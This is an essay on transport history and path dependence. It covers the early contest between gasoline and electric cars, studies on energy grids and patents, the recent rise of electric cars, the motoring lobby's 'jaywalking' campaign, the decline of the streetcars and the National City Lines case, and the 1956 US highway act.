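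The census figures were out of date before most people saw them. When the trade journal *Motor World* printed them in September 1902, it added that gasoline now undoubtedly led. In 1904 one company, Olds Motor Works, built more than 5,000 low-priced gasoline cars, more than all the country's makers of steam and electric cars combined.

### Why gasoline pulled ahead

Gasoline cars had been ahead for years before the two developments often credited with their success. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, for about $850, and Cadillac introduced the electric starter, which replaced the hand crank, in 1912. Both help to explain why the other engines never recovered. By 1912 the Model T cost $600, and no electric car could compete with it for ordinary buyers.

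Electric cars also cost much more than gasoline cars in 1900, but Rhodes doubts that price decided the matter so early, because nearly all the buyers were rich men. They wanted to tour the countryside, but an electric car generally went 40 to 60 miles on good, flat roads and then needed many hours of charging. Small towns and rural areas had almost no electricity. Gasoline was a cheap by-product of making kerosene for lamps, so a national network already distributed both fuels. Many women, including Henry Ford's wife, preferred electric cars, but men bought most of the cars.

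Carmakers also knew that most families would never be able to afford two cars, so they looked for one design that could do everything. A gasoline car was adequate for almost all trips, even though an electric car was better for some.

Kirsch accepts that gasoline cars had real advantages but thinks business failures and mistaken expectations also mattered. The Electric Vehicle Company planned to run 12,000 electric taxis in the big cities but put only about 2,000 into service. Their batteries weighed a ton and needed replacing after each trip, and the company defaulted in 1907. People blamed electric vehicles in general, although the company had also made a questionable bet on selling rides instead of cars. Thomas Edison announced in 1901 that he was close to a much better battery. After a false start in 1903, it went on sale in 1909 and fell far short of expectations. Kirsch says that many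 people who would have liked an electric car spent these years waiting or bought a gasoline car instead. Unlike the firms in Arthur's model, car buyers could wait, and their waiting helped gasoline cars.

Some historians give more weight to individuals. John Rae observed that no outstanding automotive engineer went into business making steam or electric cars, and Charles McLaughlin claimed that steam would have won if Ford had chosen it. The Stanley brothers built excellent steam cars but avoided mass production. McLaughlin's claim is hard to reconcile with the figures for 1904, because Olds had found a large market for cheap gasoline cars four years before the Model T.

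### Electricity grids and the choice of engine

James Flink, another historian of the car, concluded that gasoline won because it was inherently superior. There was little systematic evidence for checking such judgements until Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, assembled data on more than 36,000 passenger car models made in the United States between 1895 and 1942.

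Anthropocene's *Q* (2021), a magazine report on the study, describes how Taalbi and Nielsen matched each car model's specifications with information about the local market, roads, gasoline supply and electricity generation. They then built a statistical model of how manufacturers chose which type of car to produce. Such a model estimates how much each local condition raises or lowers the chance that a manufacturer chooses electric cars. For example, if two otherwise similar places differ in their electricity supply, and carmakers in the better-supplied one build more electric cars, the model attributes the difference to the supply.

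Electric cars were more expensive on average, but mostly because manufacturers aimed them at wealthy buyers. After adjusting for performance and other features, Taalbi and Nielsen found that electric and gasoline cars cost about the same. Their ranges were also similar, and grew at similar rates from the mid-1890s to the mid-1910s. In their Scientific American article *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, Taalbi and Nielsen put the average range of an electric car in the 1910s at about 90 miles. This is well above the 40 to 60 miles that Rhodes gives, perhaps because specifications describe new cars in good conditions. Even with equal range, gasoline cars had an advantage on long journeys because drivers could refill the tank in minutes.

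Infrastructure strongly influenced what manufacturers built. Makers of electric cars tended to be in counties where electricity had arrived early and generating capacity was growing fast. Good roads also helped, because heavy batteries made electric cars perform badly on rough rural surfaces. Private utilities found it unprofitable to supply households, and in the early 1930s most homes still had poor electricity or none. Large-scale federal help came only with the Rural Electrification Act, part of Roosevelt's New Deal.

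Taalbi and Nielsen then used their model to estimate what manufacturers would have done if the grid had spread 15 or 20 years earlier, giving the America of 1902 the electricity supply it actually had in 1917 or 1922. Either change would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, especially in metropolitan areas. According to *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021), the 20-year shift might have given electric cars 68 to 79% of the market and cut CO2 emissions per car by 60%. Taalbi and Nielsen also estimate that emissions per mile from personal transport in 1940 could have been up to 75% lower. They think the most plausible result would have been a dual system, which Kirsch had also suggested, with electric cars in the cities and gasoline cars stronger in the countryside and for touring.

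### How far to trust the counterfactual

The evidence on price weakens the claim that early electric cars were simply poor value. The figure of 68 to 79% requires more assumptions, because it applies the relationship between local electricity and local production to an entire hypothetical country. Places with early electricity were also likely to have wealthier residents and shorter trips, both of which favoured electric cars. Taalbi and Nielsen allowed for roads and market conditions, but they may not have captured every such difference.

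The data also count each model once, whether manufacturers sold hundreds of thousands of it or a few dozen. They therefore don't directly measure market share, which a single design such as the Model T could greatly affect.

Gasoline cars would have kept some advantages with a better grid. Charging would still have taken hours, and rich buyers would still have wanted to tour. Even the grid of 1922 missed a large part of the country, and most homes still lacked a good supply a decade later. It is also unclear how families who could afford only one car would have managed under the proposed dual system, since electric cars were unsuitable for long trips. They might have used trains or rented a gasoline car, but manufacturers thought a single all-purpose car was the better choice.

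Competitors would have reacted too. Oil companies might have cut prices or opened filling stations sooner, and Ford would still have had strong reasons to mass-produce a cheap car. A simulation that changes the grid but keeps the estimated relationships fixed cannot show the effects of such responses. Gasoline's success in other countries doesn't settle the question either. *Lack of Infrastructure Killed Early Electric Car* points out that the car industry was international and settled on one engine, so other countries were not independent experiments.

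The same post suggests that history could have changed as late as 1914, when Henry Ford was working with Edison on a cheap electric car with a range of 50 to 100 miles. Ford invested $1.5 million before abandoning the project in a disagreement over batteries. The project is a good example of Arthur's small events, but it probably came too late to change the outcome. By Rhodes's account, electric cars had already lost nearly all their share of the market, and Ford would have had to compete with his own Model T.

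The more persuasive evidence for path dependence is that manufacturers did not return to electric cars when the grid eventually spread. If only the current supply of electricity had mattered, its growth should have brought at least some of them back. Taalbi and Nielsen conclude that the industry had essentially locked itself into gasoline cars by the 1910s. So if grids had spread earlier, it seems quite likely that electric cars would have had a larger and longer-lasting role in cities, but a national share of around three-quarters is much more speculative.

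### How the lead reinforced itself

Once gasoline cars were ahead, network effects and learning made them more attractive. Rhodes quotes the economist Richard Nelson, who pointed out that people who learned to drive in a gasoline car tended to buy one. As the number of drivers grew, oil companies could profitably open filling stations along highways, search for more oil and develop cheaper ways of refining it. Each of these developments made the next gasoline car more useful or cheaper to run. A filling station could start with just a tank and a hand pump, so it could open before the electricity grid reached it.

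Repair skills worked in a similar way. A small-town mechanic would learn to fix the cars his neighbours owned, and buyers would prefer cars he could fix. Steam cars even lost some of their infrastructure. Their drivers had refilled boilers from roadside horse troughs, which disappeared as cars replaced horses.

In February 1914 the Electric Vehicle Association of America published specifications for a standard plug, so that different makes of electric car could share charging stations. By then few people were buying electric cars, so a standard plug could do little to help.

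### Path dependence in car patents

Research can also reinforce an early choice. A company with a large staff of engine designers will probably find its next improvement in engines. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, measured this effect using car patents from around the world. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as "clean" and patents on internal combustion engines as "dirty". They left out trivial inventions by counting only those patented at all three main offices, in Europe, Japan and the United States, which gave them 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents from 1978 to 2005.

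The main analysis follows 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. It relates the number of patents each produced in a year to its own earlier patents, the earlier patents of others working in the same countries, and the price of fuel. Aghion and colleagues treated past patents as a stock of knowledge that loses a fifth of its value every year. They calculated a separate fuel price for each firm. If a firm had taken out 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American fuel prices received two-thirds of the weight and German prices one-third, before a further adjustment for the size of each economy. They based these weights on patents from before 1986 so that later inventions could not affect them.

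Their main estimates imply these changes in the number of new patents:

| A 10% increase in | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| the firm's own stock of clean patents | +3.1% | about 0 |
| the firm's own stock of dirty patents | +1.4% | +5.6% |
| other firms' clean patents nearby | +2.7% | −0.9% |
| other firms' dirty patents nearby | −1.7% | +1.5% |
| the price of fuel | +9.7% | −5.7% |

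Firms that had more experience with engines produced more of both engine and clean patents, but the effect on engine patents was four times as large. By these estimates, a firm that starts with twice as many engine patents as an otherwise identical firm will produce about 47% more new engine patents but only about 10% more clean ones. The patents of nearby firms have an effect in the same direction, so a region that specializes in engines tends to keep doing so.

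The strength of this feedback determines whether it amounts to lock-in. If every firm's stock of dirty patents doubled, the combined effects of own and nearby patents would multiply new dirty patents by 2^(0.557 + 0.151), or about 1.63. Because new patents would rise proportionally less than the stock, the head start would gradually shrink as old knowledge lost its value. On these figures, past patenting slows a shift away from dirty technology for a long time but doesn't prevent it.

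That conclusion depends on the statistical method. Some firms may simply be good at designing engines, which would increase both their past and future patents even if one had no effect on the other. Aghion and colleagues used several methods to separate lasting differences between firms from the effects of past work. In a check that replaced fuel prices with fuel taxes, the estimated effect of a firm's own engine patents was 0.546 with their preferred method, close to the main estimate, but 1.071 with another. A value above 1 means that a head start would grow. The preferred method fitted the data best, but the gap is large enough to leave doubt about how strong path dependence was.

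Fuel prices had a substantial effect in the main estimates, so firms responded to changed conditions despite their history. The evidence that expensive fuel discouraged dirty patents is stronger than the evidence that it encouraged clean ones. In the check with fuel taxes, all three methods showed a clear fall in dirty patents, but only the preferred method showed a clear rise in clean patents. Aghion and colleagues found no significant effect from emission rules or, to their surprise, from government research subsidies.

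Aghion and colleagues also simulated how long clean technology would need to catch up. With fuel prices kept at their 2005 level, the stock of clean patents overtook the dirty stock only well after 2030. With a permanent worldwide price increase of 10%, this still happened after 2030, while an increase of 40% brought it forward to 2020. If the higher prices also cut yearly economic growth by a quarter of a percentage point, it was delayed by two years. They present these results as rough explorations, not forecasts.

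Their work also bears on whether the outcome was inefficient. Road transport produced 16.5% of the world's CO2 emissions in 2009, and drivers and carmakers did not bear the full cost. A free market would therefore produce too much dirty innovation even if everyone had perfect foresight, and path dependence makes the error last longer. Margolis told Rhodes that entrepreneurs would switch to electric cars once the total benefits clearly exceeded the total costs. But an entrepreneur earns nothing from cleaner air unless a tax, subsidy or regulation puts a price on it. Of the critics' three degrees of path dependence, the original choice of gasoline looks like the second, a reasonable decision that people later regretted, while keeping gasoline after the damage was known comes closer to the third.

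### The return of electric cars

General Motors began leasing an electric car, the EV1, to a small group of drivers in 1996, then ended the experiment and scrapped the cars because the program cost too much. In 2014, Toyota's retired head of advanced technology in the United States still expected the market for electric cars to remain small. By December 2025, more than a quarter of cars sold worldwide were electric, according to Carbon Brief's *How to steer EVs towards the road of 'mass adoption'* (2025).

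Better batteries were the largest technical change. Lithium-ion batteries improved even while few people drove electric cars, because makers of phones, laptops and other portable electronics spent years paying for better ones. Carmakers could then start with batteries that another industry had developed, and their own growing orders pushed the price down further. Battery packs cost roughly 90% less per kilowatt-hour in 2024 than in 2010, according to BloombergNEF's annual survey.

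Falling battery prices were not enough to give electric cars an early lead. *With great power (prices) comes great tail pipe emissions?* (2023) cites research showing that an electric car in France was already cheaper than a comparable gasoline or diesel car over five years by 2020, but it still cost substantially more to buy. Norway addressed the purchase price by taxing new gasoline and diesel cars heavily and exempting electric cars from purchase tax and value-added tax.

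Drivers also hesitate to buy electric cars when there are few charging stations, and companies hesitate to build stations when there are few electric cars. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision*, by van Dijk, Delacrétaz and Lanz, examines this problem in 422 Norwegian municipalities between 2010 and 2017. Companies tend to install chargers where they expect electric cars, so the researchers used two statistical strategies to isolate the chargers' effect on sales. According to a summary by the MIT Center for Energy and Environmental Policy Research, the first stations had a lasting and increasing effect, while additional chargers mattered less as the network grew. Opening more stations also increased sales more than adding charging points to existing ones, which suggests that drivers were worried about being stranded.

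Arthur's model predicts this pattern. It also fits Taalbi and Nielsen's account of 1900, although the Norwegian evidence is much stronger because it tracks actual purchases as the network grew. Electric cars made up about 89% of Norway's new car sales in 2024 and more than 90% in 2025. The electric share kept rising even after the government began charging value-added tax on the most expensive electric cars in 2023. But gasoline cars were still heavily taxed, so this does not show that the market would now sustain itself without any policy.

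China combined subsidies for buyers with requirements for manufacturers, and some of its largest cities made it much easier to get a licence plate for an electric car. The national purchase subsidy ended in 2022, although buyers continued to receive tax relief. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids, which also have a gasoline engine, made up nearly half of China's new passenger car sales in 2024 and more than half in 2025. China also built up a large battery industry, so its carmakers benefited from experience in making both batteries and cars.

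The United States had the old problem of incompatible plugs, with three charging standards in use from 2011 to 2015. Manufacturers had an incentive to build charging stations that only their own customers could use, much as early railways built lines on which only their own trains could run. In *Compatibility and Investment in the U.S. Electric Vehicle Market*, Li (2019) estimated how buyers in those years responded to prices and charging networks, then simulated the market with a single standard. In the simulation, sales of electric cars rose by 20.8%, manufacturers built 2.8% fewer charging locations, and consumers gained about $500 million. These figures do not measure an actual change of standard, but they give an idea of what an agreement like the one proposed in 1914 might be worth. From 2023, most carmakers selling in the United States agreed to adopt Tesla's plug.

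American policy then changed direction. In 2025 Congress ended the federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for electric cars bought after 30 September. It also revoked California's permission to enforce its planned phase-out of new gasoline cars, and abolished the fines for carmakers that missed federal fuel economy standards. Cox Automotive's estimates put electric cars at about 10% of new sales in the third quarter of 2025 and about 6% in the fourth. This fall overstates the lasting effect, because some buyers had rushed to claim the credit before it expired. Even so, American demand still depended on policy, and manufacturers had to plan new models without knowing which rules would apply when the cars went on sale. In 2021 Nielsen had warned that such stop-and-go policies discourage buyers and producers from committing to a technology.

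### New sales and cars on the road

A country can sell mostly electric cars for years while most of its drivers still use gasoline or diesel. Taalbi and Nielsen assume that a new gasoline car stays on the road for about 20 years. If every car lasted 20 years and total sales stayed constant, each year's sales would replace 5% of the cars in use. If the electric share of sales then rose evenly from zero to 100% over ten years, electric cars would make up only about 25% of cars on the road at the end of that decade, and they would need another five years to reach half.

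In September 2024, the Norwegian Road Federation counted more electric cars than gasoline cars in Norway for the first time, 754,303 to 753,905. Electric cars were still only about 27% of the country's 2.8 million cars, and diesel cars outnumbered them. In China, electric cars and plug-in hybrids were about 9% of all vehicles in use at the end of 2024, although their share of new sales was much larger. Some households also keep their old car when they buy an electric one, so the number of cars grows and gasoline use falls more slowly.

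*The economics of the electric vehicle transition* (Eliott, Harper and Nguyen-Tien, 2026) describes the transition as path dependent, since it involves supply chains and charging networks as well as cars. Yet carmakers and governments could attempt it without rebuilding everything that had grown up around gasoline. An electric car uses the same lanes, bridges, garages and driving skills as the car it replaces, which greatly reduces the switching cost. Only the fuel supply and some repair work have to change, and the old and new networks can operate side by side for decades.

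Switching from gasoline to electric cars does little to reduce car dependence. A family that needs two cars to reach work, school and the shops will still need two if both are electric. Street layouts and the distances between buildings can last far longer than any car, and electric cars take up as much road space and parking as gasoline ones.

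## Streetcars, cars and the rules of the street

A car needs road space whatever its engine, and in 1910 American drivers had no special claim to it. Pedestrians, streetcars, horse-drawn wagons, pushcart sellers and children at play shared the streets. By 1930 most city people accepted, sometimes grudgingly, that busy streets were for motor vehicles and that everybody else could enter them only under set conditions. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), a history of the word "jaywalker", argues that this change had to come before construction, because engineers could not build fast roads through a city while people on foot still had an equal right to the whole roadway.

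### Equal rights to the roadway

By custom and common law, anyone could use the street as long as they did not endanger or obstruct others. In Chicago in 1926, pedestrians could still legally walk on any part of any road at any time. In 1921, a judge struck down a rule in Joliet, Illinois, that required people to cross at right angles or on crosswalks. Motorists were in a weaker position. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* quotes a New York traffic judge who said in 1923 that driving was a privilege, which the state could restrict or withdraw.

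Early speed limits followed the same thinking. In 1906 the median state limit for cities was 10 miles an hour, and by 1919 Indiana had raised its limit only from 8 to 10. Police could hardly enforce such limits, but anyone selling cars had a lot at stake, because much of a car's value in a city depended on how fast other people would let it go. Ignoring stops, a five-mile trip takes about 38 minutes in a streetcar averaging 8 miles an hour, 30 minutes in a car at 10 miles an hour, and 12 minutes in a car at 25.

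Norton estimates that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians, and according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, half of them were children under 16. Most newspapers blamed the drivers, and so did juries, almost regardless of the facts of a case. Bereaved parents dedicated public monuments to their children.

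In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Many police chiefs also supported the idea. When a magazine for city officials surveyed them, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them. Cincinnati's car businesses organized a large and well-funded campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it by seven to one.

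Norton thinks the Cincinnati fight, more than any other, taught the car industry that it had to change people's minds about what streets were for. He also argues that a democratic majority did not choose this change, which is harder to reconcile with the Cincinnati vote. The campaign's money probably changed many votes, but motorists were a minority, and the seven-to-one margin suggests that many people without cars did not want to slow all cars down.

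### The invention of jaywalking

Carmakers, dealers, taxi companies and motoring clubs called themselves "motordom". Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned his colleagues that anger over traffic deaths could lead to almost unbearable restrictions on driving. He proposed to persuade people that streets were made for vehicles and that pedestrians were responsible for their own safety.

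Rules alone had not kept pedestrians out of the roadway. Cities began painting crosswalks in 1915, but most pedestrians ignored them. When police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the street, some women hit them with parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement.

Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was an unsophisticated person from the country, so a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. By 1909, Chicago drivers were using the word in reply to pedestrians who called them joyriders. At first it could also mean someone who got in the way of others on the sidewalk, but safety campaigns narrowed its meaning and taught it to millions. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa Claus suit shouted it at careless walkers through a megaphone. In 1921, Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids handed offenders cards explaining that cutting corners had been acceptable when traffic was horse-drawn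 but was now dangerous. At a New York parade, a clown played a jaywalker while a slow Model T ran into him again and again.

The carmakers' trade association sent newspapers blank forms for recording accidents, collected the completed forms, and returned statistics on who was to blame. George Graham, who ran the scheme, had already announced that most accidents would turn out to be the pedestrian's fault. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 119 articles up to 1922 that used "jaywalker" or a related word, and 124 in 1924 alone. "Jaywalker" also entered a standard American dictionary that year.

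Some pedestrians answered with "jay driver", but the term never caught on. Norton's explanation is that no organization as powerful as motordom promoted it, and that a person in control of a fast modern machine did not look much like a simpleton.

Los Angeles turned the new idea into law. In 1924 its traffic commission, which car interests dominated, hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, who proposed a new ordinance. From January 1925, it required pedestrians downtown to stay within crosswalks, obey traffic signals, and raise a hand to stop oncoming cars where there was no signal. McClintock said openly that the old rule of equal rights in all parts of the roadway must give way to modern transportation.

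The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while the public learned the rules, and in the final week every radio station in the city broadcast nightly talks about them. Police then blew whistles at most offenders instead of fining them, so that passers-by would laugh at them. This also avoided the risk that a pedestrian would go to court and find a judge willing to uphold the common law. A year later, a reporter found that people were obeying the signals and that police were arresting those who didn't. In the late 1920s, automotive groups spread the Los Angeles methods to other cities with the support of the US Department of Commerce.

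### How rights can entrench a technology before its roads exist

The Los Angeles rules needed little more than paint, signs and whistles. The city had yet to build its freeways, and the federal government would not pay for most American urban highways until decades later. But the rules started several kinds of feedback. Faster travel made a car more useful in town, so more people had a reason to buy one and then to defend the rules. Heavier traffic made the roadway more dangerous, so pedestrians stayed out of it and drivers met fewer obstacles. Traffic engineers stopped blaming motorists for congestion and began to treat it as a shortage of road.

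Schools taught the rules to children who had never known any others. By the late 1920s, the American Automobile Association led the field in classroom safety lessons. In Detroit in 1925, 1,300 children watched a student jury convict a twelve-year-old of jaywalking and sentence him to wash blackboards for a week.

The ordinance alone did not amount to lock-in, because a city council could have repealed it in 1925 with almost no disruption. Repeal became disruptive later, after people had bought cars, moved further from their jobs and paid for roads, expecting drivers to keep their priority.

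The law against jaywalking was probably not essential to the car's takeover of the streets. It mattered more that people generally accepted that drivers could go fast and everyone else had to keep out of the way. Norton notes that many people went on crossing wherever they thought it safe, and that drivers could clear a street through fear alone. Pedestrians in Britain are still allowed to cross most roads where they like, yet cars took over its streets too.

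### Why the streetcar companies ran out of money

Streetcar companies had agreements with cities that became outdated. A city granted a company a franchise, the right to run rails along public streets, often as a monopoly. In return, the company typically charged a fixed fare of five cents, paid special taxes, paved the street around its tracks and cleared the snow. Many of these duties dated from the time of horse-drawn streetcars, when the company's animals wore out the paving.

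Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920, so a five-cent fare lost about half its value while wages and the price of materials rose. By 1918, half of the country's streetcar mileage was run by companies in bankruptcy. *Paving the Way for Buses* (Span, 2003), a combative magazine history, describes how Mayor John Hylan of New York refused the companies' appeals for relief. In 1924 one of them, New York Railways, offered to tear up about 46 miles of track and run buses instead, partly to avoid its next paving bill.

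Companies in this position put off replacing worn equipment. New York Railways had 1,500 streetcars and bought its last new ones in 1914, according to Wilkins (1995) in *The New Electric Railway Journal*. Elsewhere too, passengers often sat on wooden seats in noisy vehicles that ran on worn track. Those who could afford a car had a more comfortable alternative.

Passengers who switched to cars slowed down those who still rode the streetcar, because drivers used the same lanes as the rails and a streetcar can't steer around a traffic jam. Suppose a line has a ten-mile round trip and its streetcars average 10 miles an hour. Each round trip takes an hour, so running a streetcar every five minutes requires 12 vehicles and crews. If traffic cuts the average to 8 miles an hour, the round trip takes 75 minutes and the same service requires 15. The company collects no more in fares for the extra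 three. If it runs only 12, passengers wait longer for a slower ride, and some of them stop riding.

Streetcar companies paid about the same for track, paving and taxes however many people rode. This created a network effect in reverse, in which a company that lost passengers had to cut service, which drove away more passengers.

Wilkins dates the peak in ridership to the mid-1920s, with a sharp fall afterwards. Passengers returned during the Second World War, but the decline resumed when the war ended. Government decisions in the 1930s made recovery harder. Federal money for road building created jobs in the Depression, but federal policy discouraged spending it on streets with streetcar tracks. City officials, who wanted the rails out of the way of traffic, pressed streetcar companies to switch to buses.

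The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 also hurt the streetcars, apparently unintentionally. Power companies owned many of the lines, sold them electricity, and could offset their losses against tax. The act broke up the tangled holding companies that had cost investors large sums, which led power companies to sell their streetcars. Lines that had relied on a wealthy parent company now had to survive on fares.

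Buses had none of the old franchise duties and used streets that the city paved. Span cites research by David St. Clair that found buses cost less to operate than streetcars on lightly used lines between 1935 and 1950. On the busiest lines, Span says, streetcars were cheaper even with their extra burdens. Under fairer rules, a transit company might therefore have switched its quiet lines to buses and kept streetcars on the rest. That would have required new vehicles, and only three American and Canadian cities managed to re-equip entirely with the PCC, the industry's modern standard streetcar.

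### The National City Lines case

General Motors, which made buses, set up a subsidiary in the early 1930s to buy small transit systems and convert them to buses. The subsidiary did this in Kalamazoo and Saginaw, Michigan, and in Springfield, Ohio, but voters in Portland, Oregon, rejected the plan. The American Transit Association censured the subsidiary for serving its parent's interests, and the subsidiary closed in 1935.

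The next year General Motors began backing National City Lines, a holding company that grew out of a two-bus business Roy Fitzgerald and his brother started in Minnesota in 1920. Firestone Tire, Phillips Petroleum, Standard Oil of California and Mack Trucks also invested in National City Lines or its affiliates. In exchange, the transit companies had to buy their buses, tyres and fuel from the investors.

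By 1947 National City Lines owned or controlled 46 transit systems in 45 cities. Span counts about 62 transit companies bought by National City Lines and its affiliates, and says the buyers ended streetcar service at 23 of them and removed some lines in Baltimore, Los Angeles, Oakland, Philadelphia and St. Louis. Wilkins puts the number of companies bought at perhaps 60, and points out that in a number of these cities the streetcars were gone before the takeover.

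In April 1947 a federal grand jury indicted nine corporations and seven of their officers and directors, as Judge Lindley recounts in the appeal ruling of 1951. The first count alleged that they had conspired to gain control of transit companies and form a monopoly. The second alleged that they had conspired to monopolize the sale of buses and supplies to the companies that National City Lines owned. In 1949 the jury acquitted the defendants on the first count and convicted most of them on the second, and the appeal court upheld the convictions. General Motors paid a fine of $5,000 and its treasurer a fine of $1. The trial judge said he might not have reached the jury's conclusion.

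Neither count concerned the destruction of streetcars, so the court did not convict General Motors of destroying them. Span is also wrong to say that the company was acquitted of this. Planetizen's *The Real Story Behind the Death of Streetcars in the United States* wrongly attributes the finding of a conspiracy to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. National City Lines* (Rutledge, 1948) concerned where the government could bring a parallel civil suit.

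### Whether General Motors destroyed the streetcars

In a 1974 report, Bradford Snell, a lawyer on the staff of a US Senate subcommittee, argued that General Motors replaced streetcars with unpleasant buses so that passengers would give up and buy cars. According to CounterPunch's *What Happened to the Streetcars* (2008), he started from the premise that car companies had run out of new buyers by the mid-1920s. Slater (1997), in *General Motors and the Demise of Streetcars*, quotes Snell as saying that the government had criminally charged the company over the destruction of 100 electric rail systems. Slater replies that streetcars were dying out anyway, and that selling buses to transit companies was no more sinister than selling cars to people with horses.

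The dates mostly contradict Snell's account. When General Motors began to finance National City Lines, ridership had been falling for about a decade, and companies operating half the industry's mileage had been bankrupt 18 years earlier. San Antonio replaced its last streetcars with buses in 1933, after the city offered money to get rid of them. When an affiliate of National City Lines bought the Salt Lake City system in 1944, only part of one route was left, and it was running only because of a wartime order.

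Cities that National City Lines never controlled provide a rough comparison. Wilkins lists two dozen places where nobody has documented any role for the company, including Chicago, Detroit, Washington and Seattle, and nearly all of them gave up most or all of their streetcars. So did most Canadian cities. Minneapolis, which is also on his list, finished tearing up its rails in 1954 and replaced its streetcars with General Motors buses. Baltimore and St. Louis, which National City Lines did control, still had streetcars in the early 1960s, long after most of the other cities had given them up.

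Los Angeles is the most famous example but one of the weakest. National City Lines never owned the Pacific Electric, the large suburban network whose routes shaped the city, although an affiliate took over some of its local lines. The separate Los Angeles Railway had decided before the war that only three of its lines were worth keeping. National City Lines took control of it in 1945 and kept five running. A public authority closed the last of them in 1963.

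Snell's defenders have some good points. Guilbault, replying to Wilkins, complains that the law kept electrical companies from owning transit while car, oil and rubber companies were free to buy it. The streetcar therefore lost its wealthy sponsor at about the time several others began backing the bus. Cudahy (1998), in *General Motors and Mass Transit...Again*, argues that public policy played a large part in the change. But he also remembers the buses as more comfortable, which does not fit Snell's theory that they were meant to repel passengers.

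In a letter published by American Heritage as *The Streetcar Conspiracy*, a transport planner says that Washington's streetcars ran on 18% of the route mileage, carried half the passengers and made a profit, while the buses lost money. This shows that some streetcar lines were still worth running, but not that streetcars were better in general, because they had the busiest routes and would probably have compared well with any vehicle running on the quiet ones.

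Wilkins himself accepts that National City Lines meant to abandon all its rail service eventually, and that a case could be made for preserving major lines in its five largest cities. Its purchases may well have mattered there. The streetcar lines that survived elsewhere often had a tunnel or a political defender. Federal money for public transit began to arrive in 1964, so a line that lasted another ten years might have been saved. The main advantage of keeping streetcars was that the track was already paid for, and companies lost that advantage when they pulled up the rails. E. Jay Quinby, a rail enthusiast who warned city officials about National City Lines in 1946, asked who would finance another electric system after the first had gone. Taxpayers in Los Angeles, Baltimore, Portland and other cities have since spent billions on new rail systems.

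General Motors probably hastened the end of some streetcar systems and sold a lot of buses in the process, but it is very unlikely to have caused the national decline of streetcars.

### Deliberate action and accident

Unlike the technologies in Arthur's model, the car had determined promoters. Motordom was most effective around 1924, when people still disagreed about what streets were for. A few years of publicity and one well-designed ordinance helped establish lasting rules. The investors in National City Lines spent far more from 1936 onwards, but the streetcar industry was already in decline by then. The timing of these efforts mattered more than their size, as with the subsidies in Arthur's model.

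The outcome also bears on Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that an owner who stands to profit will steer a market towards the better technology. Carmakers could recover the cost of their campaign by selling cars. Nobody could charge for children's safe play in the street, so that use of the road had no comparably strong sponsor, however valuable it was. A technology with a well-financed sponsor is one that somebody can profit from, but not necessarily the one that benefits the public most.

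The decisions that hurt streetcars most were also deliberate, but people made them for other reasons. City officials fixed fares to protect passengers, and Congress broke up the utility holding companies to protect investors. These decisions were major, but in the contest between streetcars and cars they were accidents in much the same sense as Arthur's small events.

David's test for path dependence is whether anyone selected the path by weighing the consequences that now seem important. Hayes wanted to avert restrictions on driving, and McClintock wanted traffic to move. They got much of what they wanted, but neither was deciding whether people in cities would be able to manage without a car.

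## Highways and suburbs in the United States

By the early 1950s drivers had priority on American city streets and most streetcar systems were shrinking or gone, but the country had few fast roads. According to *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (Baum-Snow, 2007), only 341 miles of the future interstate system existed in 1950 as limited-access highway, which vehicles can enter and leave only at interchanges. By 1990 the system had 43,420 miles. Over those four decades the population of large metropolitan areas grew by 72%, while the number of people living within the 1950 boundaries of their central cities fell by 17%. Economists disagree about how much of this shift the highways caused.

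### The 1956 act and its trust fund

Congress authorized a national highway network in 1944 but dedicated no money to it until 1952, when it offered $25 million and asked the states to match it dollar for dollar. Two years later it raised the federal share to 60%. A 1956 act raised the share to 90% and committed about $25 billion over 13 years to a 41,000-mile system, according to Weingroff's *Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956*. The whole federal government spent $70.6 billion in fiscal 1956, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Highway Policy Under President Eisenhower, 1955-1956*, so the 13-year commitment equaled about a third of one year's federal spending.

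With $10 million of its own, a state could build a $20 million highway under the 1952 terms and a $100 million highway under the 1956 terms. A state that wanted a transit line instead got no federal help until 1964 and little for some years after. The 90% federal share also made some poor projects attractive to states. If a $100 million freeway was worth only $20 million to a state, the state still gained by building it, because it paid only $10 million. A national network benefits travellers from elsewhere, which justifies some federal contribution, but a commuter route into a city mostly serves the people who live nearby.

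Before 1956, road spending came out of the general budget and had no formal link to fuel taxes. President Eisenhower's advisers first proposed to borrow about $20 billion and repay it from fuel taxes until 1987. Senator Harry Byrd, who chaired the Finance Committee and detested debt, objected that interest would add $11.5 billion and that repayments would use up fuel tax revenue for 22 years after the construction money ran out. The Senate rejected the plan. In July 1955 the House considered a bill that would instead have raised taxes on fuel, tyres and trucks. Truckers, oil companies and rubber companies lobbied hard against it, and the House defeated it by 292 votes to 123.

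Nine months later, a bill with the same spending and roughly the same new revenue passed the House by 388 to 19. It taxed truckers less and gave urban areas a better share of the money. It also raised the gasoline tax from two cents a gallon to three and put the revenue into a Highway Trust Fund that could be spent only on highways. In the meantime, every member of Congress had received a book of maps showing planned routes in 100 urban areas, so the trust fund was only one of several reasons for the reversal.

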